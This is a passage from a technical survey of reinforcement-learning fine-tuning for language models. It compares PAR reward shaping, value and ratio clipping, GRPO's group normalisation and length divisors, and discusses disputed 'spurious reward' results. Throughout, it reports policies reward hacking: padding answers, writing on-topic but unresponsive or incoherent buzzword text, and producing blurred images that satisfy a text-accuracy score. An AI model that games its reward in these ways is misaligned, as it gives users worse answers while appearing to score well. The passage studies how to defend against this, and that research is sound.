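The worst runs failed in two ways. In the A2C run on Gemma2-2B, the unshaped proxy reward first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is reward hacking. The proxy reward then dropped to 1.7, which means training had broken down, because a policy that is exploiting its reward model doesn't lose reward. PAR prevented this breakdown in all four critic-based pairs where it occurred. It never occurred under GRPO, which has no critic.

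The gain from PAR is very large where the critic would otherwise collapse, and small or absent elsewhere. This pattern is the best evidence that a bounded reward helps mainly by stabilising the critic. On Llama 3.1-8B under GRPO, the unshaped policy's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as its reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell as the reward rose, but it ended ten points higher, so PAR reduced the hacking without stopping it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR ended three points below the unshaped policy, which is about the standard error of a win rate over 256 test prompts.

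However, GRPO differs from PPO in more than lacking a critic. It divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which undoes PAR's compression of the rewards. With this division, D's advantage in the four-response example is +1.65 for raw rewards and +1.44 for PAR, while B's goes from −0.21 to +0.17. GRPO also adds its KL penalty separately and has no discount factor, so switching to it removes the extra weight on the KL penalty and the discount on late rewards as well as the critic. Running PPO on raw rewards divided by a constant would help distinguish these explanations, because it would change the rewards' scale but not their shape. The successful min-max run is close to that test.

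A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from the AI company Reflection, gives an idea of how little PAR changes under GRPO. If a fraction $\pi$ of the responses show some behaviour, its log-odds $L$ grow at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe and $g$ is the behaviour's lead in reward over the alternatives, in within-group standard deviations. Reflection's team used the formula to predict whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. In the example, one response in four is padded, and $g$ is 2.20 for raw rewards and 1.92 for PAR. Padding would spread about 13% more slowly at the start, but it would still spread.

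Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR also does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint (the best version of the policy saved during training). A developer who tests every checkpoint and keeps the best one would gain much less from PAR than the final win rates suggest.

The comparison also included *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It uses no reward model and no sampling during training, so reward shaping doesn't apply to it. On Llama 3.1-8B, DPO reached a win rate of about 0.74, compared with 0.62 for PAR under GRPO. It also beat both GRPO runs on Gemma2-9B and both A2C runs on Qwen3-4B-Base. PAR beat DPO on Gemma2-2B under PPO, and on Qwen3-4B-Base the GRPO policies, shaped or not, beat DPO's 0.77. For ordinary dialogue data of this kind, avoiding the reward model is often at least as good as shaping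 its scores.

The human check covered only PAR with PPO on Gemma2-2B. Two of the paper's authors compared policy and starting-model responses for 200 examples from all stages of training. They preferred the policy's response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, and GPT-5-nano did so 68.5% of the time. The two authors agreed with each other on 78% of examples and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. The check makes the automatic win rates more credible, but it can't confirm PAR's lead because it didn't include any other method.

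### Other laboratories' runs

The near-zero results for unshaped PPO are not typical of the method. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 33,000 filtered UltraFeedback examples. Their unshaped PPO baseline had a length-controlled win rate of 66.3% against its starting model. They did not compare against PAR, and the two projects differ in model, judge and training code. Still, their result shows that PPO on a raw learned reward can work on this dataset, so part of PAR's large lead reflects how badly the unshaped run failed in one set-up.

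ODIN's failure is harder to explain because it did well in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A weak KL penalty isn't an obvious cause, since their PPO search included coefficients below 0.005. However, they used a larger model and fewer prompts.

The choice of defence may also depend on the kind of reward hacking. Fu and colleagues found three kinds in PPO without reward shaping: long-winded answers, answers on the right topic that ignored the request, and incoherent text full of impressive words. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "cosmic threads". Asked to compare the prices of Caribbean and Las Vegas holidays, another described the Caribbean at length and never compared prices. Removing the reward for length would discourage long-winded answers but not incoherent ones. A bound on the total reward limits what the policy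 can gain from either.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), an independent group, used PAR as a baseline in *GEOALIGN*. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on Anthropic's preference data and used another language model to score the answers from 0 to 1. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, PAR averaged 0.849 and plain GRPO 0.835. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.876 and 0.867. Their own method, which replaces responses that would push the policy in an unusual direction, scored 0.889 on both models.

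These gains are weak evidence for the sigmoid because the scores involved are so small. The average test score from the reward model, ArmoRM, was 0.051 before reinforcement learning and 0.084 after plain GRPO. If PAR applied the sigmoid to such scores without rescaling them, the function was almost linear over the relevant range: even at a lead of 0.1 over the reference response, its slope is within 0.3% of its maximum. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then cancel the slope, leaving PAR nearly identical to plain GRPO. The formula assumes scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, so scores from a different kind of reward model have to be rescaled first.

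Zhou and colleagues also compared PAR with plain GRPO on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. PAR can only turn the rewards 0 and 1 into two other numbers, and GRPO turns those back into the same advantages, so the difference in accuracy between the methods gives a rough measure of noise. On the smaller model, accuracy was 39.3% with PAR and 39.8% with plain GRPO. On the larger one, it was 55.0% with PAR and 54.8% with plain GRPO. Flipping 5% of the rewards on the smaller model lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with either method.

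The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a related reward used to train a much larger system. A judge scored the policy's answers against an anchor response on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward also included a length penalty. The first version of this recipe improved to a peak and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model.

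## Clipping the critic's predictions and the policy ratio

PAR helped most where the critic would otherwise have collapsed, which suggests protecting the critic directly. *Policy Prediction Network* (2019) reports that the original PPO algorithm trained the critic with a plain squared error, and that OpenAI's PPO2 code later limited how far each of the critic's predictions could move in one update. Like the ratio clipping that PPO applies to the policy, this limit restricts the size of an update and leaves the reward unchanged.

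### The clipped value loss

Let $V$ be the critic's current prediction for a token, $V_{\text{old}}$ its prediction when the policy sampled the response, $G$ the observed return and $d$ the bound. The clipped value loss is

$$\max\Big((V-G)^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V, V_{\text{old}}-d, V_{\text{old}}+d)-G\big)^2\Big).$$

The table shows this calculation for $V_{\text{old}}=1$, $d=0.2$ and a return of 6, which is the score of the padded response D. A negative slope means training raises $V$.

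| $V$ | Plain squared error | Error after clipping $V$ | Loss (the larger) | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | −10.0 |
| 1.1 | 24.01 | 24.01 | 24.01 | −9.8 |
| 1.5 | 20.25 | 23.04 | 23.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30.25 | 27.04 | 30.25 | −11.0 |

Once $V$ passes 1.2, the clipped error is larger. It stays at 23.04 as $V$ approaches 6, so the gradient is zero. In the last row, updates on other prompts have pushed $V$ down to 0.5, away from the return. There the plain error is larger, and the gradient still pulls $V$ back up. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the clip stops steps that move the prediction further from its old value but allows corrective ones.

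Now suppose the policy starts padding every answer to this prompt, so the return is always 6. If the clip limits the rise in the critic's prediction to 0.2 per batch, the prediction takes 25 batches to reach the inflated return. An unclipped critic that halved the remaining gap with each batch would be within 0.2 of it after five. After ten batches, a padded answer still has an advantage of 3.0 with the clip and almost none without it.

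This lag raises every response's advantage by the same amount, which limits the harm. With a prediction of 1, the advantages of D and of B, the reader's favourite, are +5.0 and +0.5. With a prediction of 6, they are 0 and −4.5. The difference is 4.5 in both cases, and a constant added to all advantages cancels out on average, as with any baseline. It doesn't cancel within one batch, where it makes whatever the policy happened to sample more likely. If the policy pads nine answers in ten, most of what it samples is padding. Value clipping therefore adds noise to the policy's updates while the rewards are inflating, and it doesn't narrow the gap between D and B.

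### Whether value clipping helps

The direct evidence on value clipping comes from simulated control tasks such as making a robot walk. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, in the study of PPO's undocumented additions discussed under reward clipping, found no evidence that it improved performance. *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 250,000 agents on five such tasks, varying dozens of design choices, and found that value clipping lowered performance regardless of the bound. These tasks have no learned reward model, so the results concern how well agents learn, not whether they exploit a flawed score. They do count against the usual reason for using value clipping, which is that it steadies learning. Shen and colleagues call it a stabilisation detail that many implementations leave out.

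Because $d$ is measured in the units of the reward, the same $d$ restricts the critic more when the reward has a wider range. At $d = 0.2$, a critic can cross PAR's whole range, from 0 to 1, in about five batches, but would need about 60 to cross a raw range of 12 points. In code that uses the clip, bounding the reward therefore also lets the critic adapt faster, which could explain a little of PAR's benefit. It can't explain all of it, because critics trained on unshaped rewards also collapsed in Fu and colleagues' runs without value clipping.

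### Training a more accurate critic

Recent work on long mathematical reasoning has instead tried to make the critic more accurate. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) examined why PPO failed on problems that need thousands of tokens of working. Soon after training began, the policy's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule-based answer check that did not take length into account, so the cause had to be elsewhere in the algorithm.

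They traced it to the way PPO computes advantages for individual tokens. Most implementations use *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which adds up the critic's surprises from token $t$ to the end of the response:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \big(r_{t+l} + V_{t+l+1} - V_{t+l}\big).$$

A smaller $\lambda$ makes the estimates less noisy but more dependent on the critic, and a common choice is 0.95. Developers usually start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which learned to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a response proceeds, which makes most of the terms in the sum positive. Early tokens have more of these terms ahead of them, so they get the largest undeserved advantages, and this teaches the policy to write less. A wrong critic can therefore bias response length even when the reward is correct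 and unshaped.

VC-PPO changes the critic's training in two ways. First, it pretrains the critic on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions are accurate, before the policy starts to learn. Second, it sets the critic's $\lambda$ to 1, so that the critic learns from the full return. With $\lambda = 0.95$, 100 tokens before the end of a response, the final reward has shrunk to 0.6% of its size, and the critic learns almost nothing about the start of a long answer. The policy can keep $\lambda = 0.95$ to limit noise. Together, these changes raised PPO's score on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 5.6 to 49.0, and removing either one lowered the score. The published algorithm trains the critic with a plain squared error and no clipping.

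Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *VAPO*, which makes seven changes to PPO, some to improve the critic and others to balance exploration. It beat critic-free methods, including GRPO, on the 2024 AIME when starting from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Neither project compared its critic with a clipped one, and both used checkable answers. Under a learned reward model, a better critic would predict sooner that padding earns 6, but it would still correctly predict a higher return for D than for B.

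### How ratio clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens

Ratio clipping applies the same idea to the policy, using the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving a gradient once its probability has risen 20% above its value at sampling.

A relative limit leaves very different amounts of room for different tokens. A token that starts at 0.02 can rise to 0.024. One that starts at 0.85 could in principle rise to 1.02, which is impossible, so its upper limit never applies. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, argued that this holds back exploration, since the policy can easily make a habitual token more common but can barely raise a rare one. In a passage that Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes, they report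 that the responses sampled for some prompts had become nearly identical. Their fix, *Clip-Higher*, uses separate bounds, $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$, with 0.2 below and 0.28 above. The rare token can then reach 0.0256. (DAPO also adds a length term to the reward, described later.)

These limits apply to one batch at a time. Ratios in the next batch are relative to the updated probabilities, so a token whose probability rises by the full 20% each time goes from 0.02 to above 0.5 in 18 batches. With DAPO's upper bound it takes 14. The limits also apply to each token separately. If all 600 tokens of D had room to rise by 20%, the probability of the whole response could grow by a factor of $1.2^{600}$, or about $10^{47}$, before the clip stopped every token's gradient. For B's 180 tokens the factor is about $10^{14}$. Real updates move most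 tokens far less than this, but the clip alone does little to limit the change in a long response's probability.

Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO did about as well on control tasks without ratio clipping as with it, provided the other additions in the code remained.

### Higher scores from random rewards

Clipping's different treatment of likely and unlikely tokens became controversial when it seemed to improve a model's mathematics without a useful reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with no KL penalty and several substitutes for the correct-answer check. The table gives the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from a starting value of 49.4%.

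| A response earns 1 if ... | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| its answer matches the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| its answer matches a known wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box | +13.8 |

Replacing the coin flip with a reward for 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses at random also eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, and only a reward that was always 0 changed nothing. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

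A random reward ought to teach nothing on average. It has no connection with the response, so every response's expected advantage is zero and so is the expected gradient. Shao and colleagues showed that clipping breaks this balance. Write $\mu$ for the average size of the positive advantages multiplied by how often they occur. The negative ones contribute $-\mu$, and within the clipping range the two cancel. Above the range, clipping removes the gradient for positive advantages and keeps it for negative ones, and below the range it does the opposite:

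$$\text{expected gradient} = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Clipping pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities. The token that starts at 0.85 can be pulled up if it falls below 0.68, but it can never rise far enough to be pulled down. The token that starts at 0.02 is pulled down as soon as it passes 0.024. Over many batches, the policy should drift towards what it already tended to write.

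In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency was to write Python code in the middle of a solution, although the model could not run it. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" also raised its accuracy, by 15.0 points, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

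Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by removing it in three ways. They deleted it from the loss, or changed either of two batch sizes so that the policy took only one gradient step per batch and the ratio stayed at 1. With clipping, accuracy rose by about 21 points and the use of code increased. None of the three unclipped versions reliably did the same in 650 steps. However, the two versions with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates. Deleting the clip from the loss kept the number of updates the same but made the outcome depend heavily on the random seed, and some of those runs still reached high accuracy. The ablation therefore does not rule out other causes. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but named clipping bias as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

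### Disagreement about the cause

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with several algorithms on the same model. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and another method that stays close to the true policy gradient. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options, without a language model, and it drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. A basic policy gradient did not. These results support the claim that GRPO has its own bias, but not that this bias reliably improves mathematical accuracy.

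Other critics doubted the size of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that when a paper claims better reasoning, its trained model should at least beat the untrained model's score with a few solved examples in the prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template, which wraps each question in fixed markers, sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template.

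Wu and colleagues also found strong signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced any problems. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these, while random rewards gave unstable and marginal gains that faded as the problems got longer.

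Memorisation and clipping could both contribute. According to Wu and colleagues, a memorised solution consists of very likely tokens, which clipping favours. In their ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5 and could move between 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping did little to raise or lower its probability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified particular layers through which training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall.

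Chen, Li and colleagues' *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) most directly challenges the clipping explanation. They followed Shao and colleagues' settings but got the opposite result from the ablation, with accuracy often rising without clipping and sometimes falling with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. It made the policy's outputs less varied, as the theory predicts, but less variety didn't consistently mean higher accuracy.

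They support this with a calculation in which the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages out, while even a small systematic correction accumulates. If the whole correction pushed in one direction, it would exceed the noise after about $17^2$, or 290, independent responses, and a training run samples many more than that.

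Their own explanation is that random rewards help strong models but not weak ones. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's solutions improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. But the Llama model's base and its teacher both showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so memorisation could explain the gain. The supporting theory can also explain only why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, not why it rises. If $n_c$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are correct, a perfect check gives the correct ones a total centred reward of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Random labels reduce this total by exactly that amount on average, which leaves an expected signal of zero whatever the model's strength.

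*Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis from October 2026, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Whichever explanation is right, a rise in a Qwen model's score on an old mathematics benchmark is poor evidence that its reward was measuring anything useful. *Spurious Rewards*, in the version accepted at ICML 2026, recommends a run with spurious rewards as a control, and tests of reward shaping on mathematics need the same control.

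### When the reward favours padding

Chen and colleagues' experiments also show what ratio clipping is for. When they trained the Llama model on random rewards without clipping, it gained 11 points of accuracy in the first 100 steps, reaching 76.6%. At about step 150, however, its gradients exploded and most of its performance was lost. With clipping, training stayed stable. Clipping limits each update, so it protects against this kind of instability whether the reward is good or bad.

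This clipping offers no comparable protection against a reward that consistently favours padding. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1 and every critic prediction equals its old value, so neither clip is active. In the four-response example, D's advantage is +4.0 and B's is −0.5, and the first step uses those values unchanged. If the code takes one step per batch, the clips never apply. If it takes several, they reduce how far the policy moves before the next batch, but that batch resets the limits and uses the same reward model. A delay of 18 batches is small in a run of thousands. This fits the search in *ODIN*, where a smaller ratio bound slightly improved the trade-off between quality and length when rewards were not clipped, but not when they were.

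The delay is also shortest where it is most needed, for habits the starting model already has. If the starting model rarely pads its answers, the upper limit on the ratio slows the first increases in padding. If it already begins a bulleted list with a probability of 0.85, the ratio cannot reach the upper limit, so clipping does not stop the policy from using lists every time.

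## Normalising rewards within a group of responses

Value clipping and ratio clipping leave the rewards unchanged, while GRPO rescales them within each group. For a group of $n$ responses with mean reward $\bar r$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ gives every prompt's advantages the same spread, whether the scores differed by ten points or by a hundredth of a point. This limits the effect of extreme scores but also enlarges trivial differences.

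### A ceiling on extreme scores

In a group of $n$ responses, no advantage can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt n$. If one response scores $d$ above the group mean, the others must fall a total of $d$ below it. Their squared distances from the mean have the smallest sum when they share that shortfall equally, so the sum for the whole group is at least $d^2 + d^2/(n-1)$. The sample standard deviation $s$ is therefore at least $d\sqrt n/(n-1)$. Dividing $d$ by this minimum gives the ceiling, which is 1.5 for a group of four, about 2.5 for eight and 3.75 for sixteen.

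The table shows what this does to the four responses from the earlier example, and what would happen if the reward model gave the padded response D a score of 60 instead of 6.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if D scored 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reader's rank 2) | 1.0 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| B (rank 1) | 1.5 | −0.18 | −0.47 |
| C (rank 4) | −0.5 | −0.89 | −0.54 |
| D (rank 3, padded) | 6.0 | +1.43 | +1.50 |

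(Some code divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, as did the earlier calculation that gave D +1.65. The ceiling is then $\sqrt{n-1}$, or 1.73 for four responses.)

Multiplying D's score by ten raises its advantage by only 5%. Without the division, the advantage would have risen from 4.0 to 44.5. But the division also shrinks the differences among the other three responses. B's lead over C falls from 0.71 to 0.07, so the best and worst of the short answers get almost the same advantage. A fixed clipping bound avoids this side effect because it lowers D's score without changing the gap between B and C.

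The ceiling also does little about ordinary padding. At a score of 6.0, D already has 95% of the highest advantage possible.

### Small differences at full size

Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers to another prompt. Three score 2.00 and one scores 2.01 because it has a bold heading. The answer with the heading gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5, the same as if the gap were 10 points. This +1.5 is slightly larger than the advantage D got for its padding. Code usually adds a constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value, $10^{-6}$, is too small to matter here.

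The KL penalty offers less protection on such prompts. GRPO divides the scores by $s$ but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the effective coefficient on the raw scale is $s\beta$, which differs from prompt to prompt. In the four-response example $s$ is 2.8, and in the group with the heading it is 0.005. Relative to the scores, the penalty is 560 times weaker on the prompt where the scores matter least.

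*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem by writing each reward as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of a group's rewards is then about $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales it to 1 on every prompt. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, it makes up 6% of the variance on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 2, and 96% on a prompt where the responses are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the division, advantages on the first prompt would be about four times as large as on the second, but the division gives the two prompts equal weight.

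A consistent bonus for headings or length does not average out over many updates the way random noise does. On prompts where the policy's answers are equally good, that bonus may be the main thing separating their scores, and group normalisation then gives it the same weight as a real difference in quality.

### How the divisor weights easy and hard prompts

With verifiable rewards, the standard deviation of a group's rewards depends only on how many answers are right. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. They called this a difficulty bias and proposed *Dr. GRPO* ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also removes a division by response length, discussed below.

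Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect exactly. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the update from that prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in weight space that makes the correct answers more likely, $\bar s_-$ is the same for the incorrect ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards (computed with $G$, not $G-1$). Without the division, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. For a group of eight, the factors are:

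| Correct answers | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Even with the division, an evenly split group has the largest factor, but it is 1.5 times that of a group with one correct answer, rather than 2.3 times. Bay and Yearick calculated that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, the division raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

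With large groups, this amounts to training on a different objective. Write $p$ for the policy's chance of solving a prompt. The undivided update follows the gradient of $p$, and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% increases the arcsine objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Raising it from 98% to 99% has the same effect as raising it from 1% to 2%.

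Extra weight on hard prompts can help. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But if only one answer in eight passes the check, and it passes because of a lucky guess or a flaw in the checker, GRPO still gives it the highest possible advantage.

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint, that group-based methods give too little credit for correct answers to hard prompts. Their argument applies only to groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since other groups produce no update. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and samples eight answers. Two-thirds of groups contain no correct answer. In the rest, the observed success rate is at least 1 in 8, so the baseline is too high, and a correct answer gets an average advantage of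 0.83 instead of 0.95 before any division.

Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias, and in the example the division makes it worse. With the true success rate, the divided advantage would be 4.4, but under their formula it can't exceed 2.6 for eight responses. The ceiling that limits an inflated score therefore also limits the credit for a rare success. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the bias in the undivided update disappears when the average includes the groups that produce no update.

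### Dividing by response length

Dr. GRPO also removes a second divisor, the response length, from the loss. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, which in effect divides a response's advantage among its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

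Liu and colleagues attribute some of the growth in response length during reinforcement learning to this divisor, although people often read that growth as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division by length in several popular open-source PPO implementations, some of which predate GRPO. When they removed both divisors, wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer, and accuracy held up.

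Other experiments fit parts of this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that training with the length divisor was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. Training was stable on a similar-sized model whose answers to the same prompt varied less in length.

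Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, accept the direction of the effect but dispute the explanation. They point out that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as enlarging the divisor. In their account, a negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in the response, including the one that ended it, so the policy becomes less likely to stop at that point. Removing the length divisor would not remove this effect. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that training on only right or only wrong answers gave the same performance trends under Dr. GRPO as under GRPO, so the length divisor did not produce them.

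The length divisor has a different effect when a learned reward model favours padding. In the four-response example, dividing D's positive advantage among its 600 tokens leaves only +0.002 per token, while C's negative advantage comes to −0.01 per token. Without the divisor, every token counts equally, and D has 61% of the group's tokens. Removing the divisor makes the update follow the reward more closely, which strengthens the push towards padding if the reward model favours it.

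Removing the length divisor doesn't guarantee short answers with checked rewards either. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with a loss that weights all tokens equally, and responses kept growing even on simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt. The paper attributes this to the loss giving longer responses more credit. This explanation is doubtful because the policy-gradient formula calls for summing over tokens, but the growth shows that the length divisor is not the only cause of long answers.

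### Training without the standard deviation

Li and colleagues tested the standard-deviation divisor with a learned reward model, the setting where it should do the most harm according to the signal-and-noise argument. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chats, with eight responses per prompt. One version used the reward model's score alone. Two others multiplied it by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group, in wording or in meaning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

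| Reward | Win rate, divided | Win rate, undivided | Distinct answers, divided | Distinct answers, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 48.7% | 52.6% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Removing the division raised the win rate by 3.5 to 5.3 points in all three cases. On creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, it added about seven points in two cases and subtracted one point in the third. With the quality score alone, the gain in variety was small, given that the model averaged 5.28 distinct answers before training. On mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards, the division made little difference.

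This pattern fits the explanation that the division amplifies noise in learned scores. But removing the division also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty on every prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the reduction in noise.

Image generation shows reward hacking more directly. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, to render requested text accurately. They scored the images on text accuracy and on several quality measures not used in training. The model learned to write legible text in noisy, blurred images. The table shows some of the results after 600 steps.

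| Training | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | Human-preference score (HPSv3) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 9.89 | 21.32 |

Removing the division barely reduced text accuracy and recovered about half of the lost aesthetic score, but only an eighth of the lost HPSv3 score. All the outside measures stayed below the untrained model's level. He and colleagues conclude that removing the division helps but is not enough. Adding a small KL penalty brought the aesthetic and HPSv3 scores back up but lowered text accuracy by six points.

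The choice between standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO seems to matter little at small scale with a reliable check. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy with two random seeds, and standard GRPO reached 52.6% with one seed. The differences between the methods are about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO seeds.

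Hou also varied the quality of the check. Randomly reversing 10% of the verdicts only shifts and rescales the average reward, and normalisation cancels both changes. The two runs with such a check kept 91% and 106% of the usual gain in accuracy. Normalisation cannot correct a check that rewards the wrong thing, such as one that tests only whether an answer has the right format. With that check, 97% of responses came to have the right format, but the runs kept only 30% and 16% of the gain.

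### A small bonus in a group of failures

The most damaging results for the standard-deviation divisor come from training agents that act over many steps. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks in up to 50 steps. Success earned 10 and failure 0. To give the agent feedback before the end, Wang also asked it to predict features of what it would observe next, and a rule scored each prediction between 0 and 1. With $\Phi_t$ as the score at step $t$, the extra reward for that step was

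$$\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The intermediate scores cancel when summed over a whole attempt, as they do under the Delta rule for reasoning steps. This leaves a total bonus of $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which is at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

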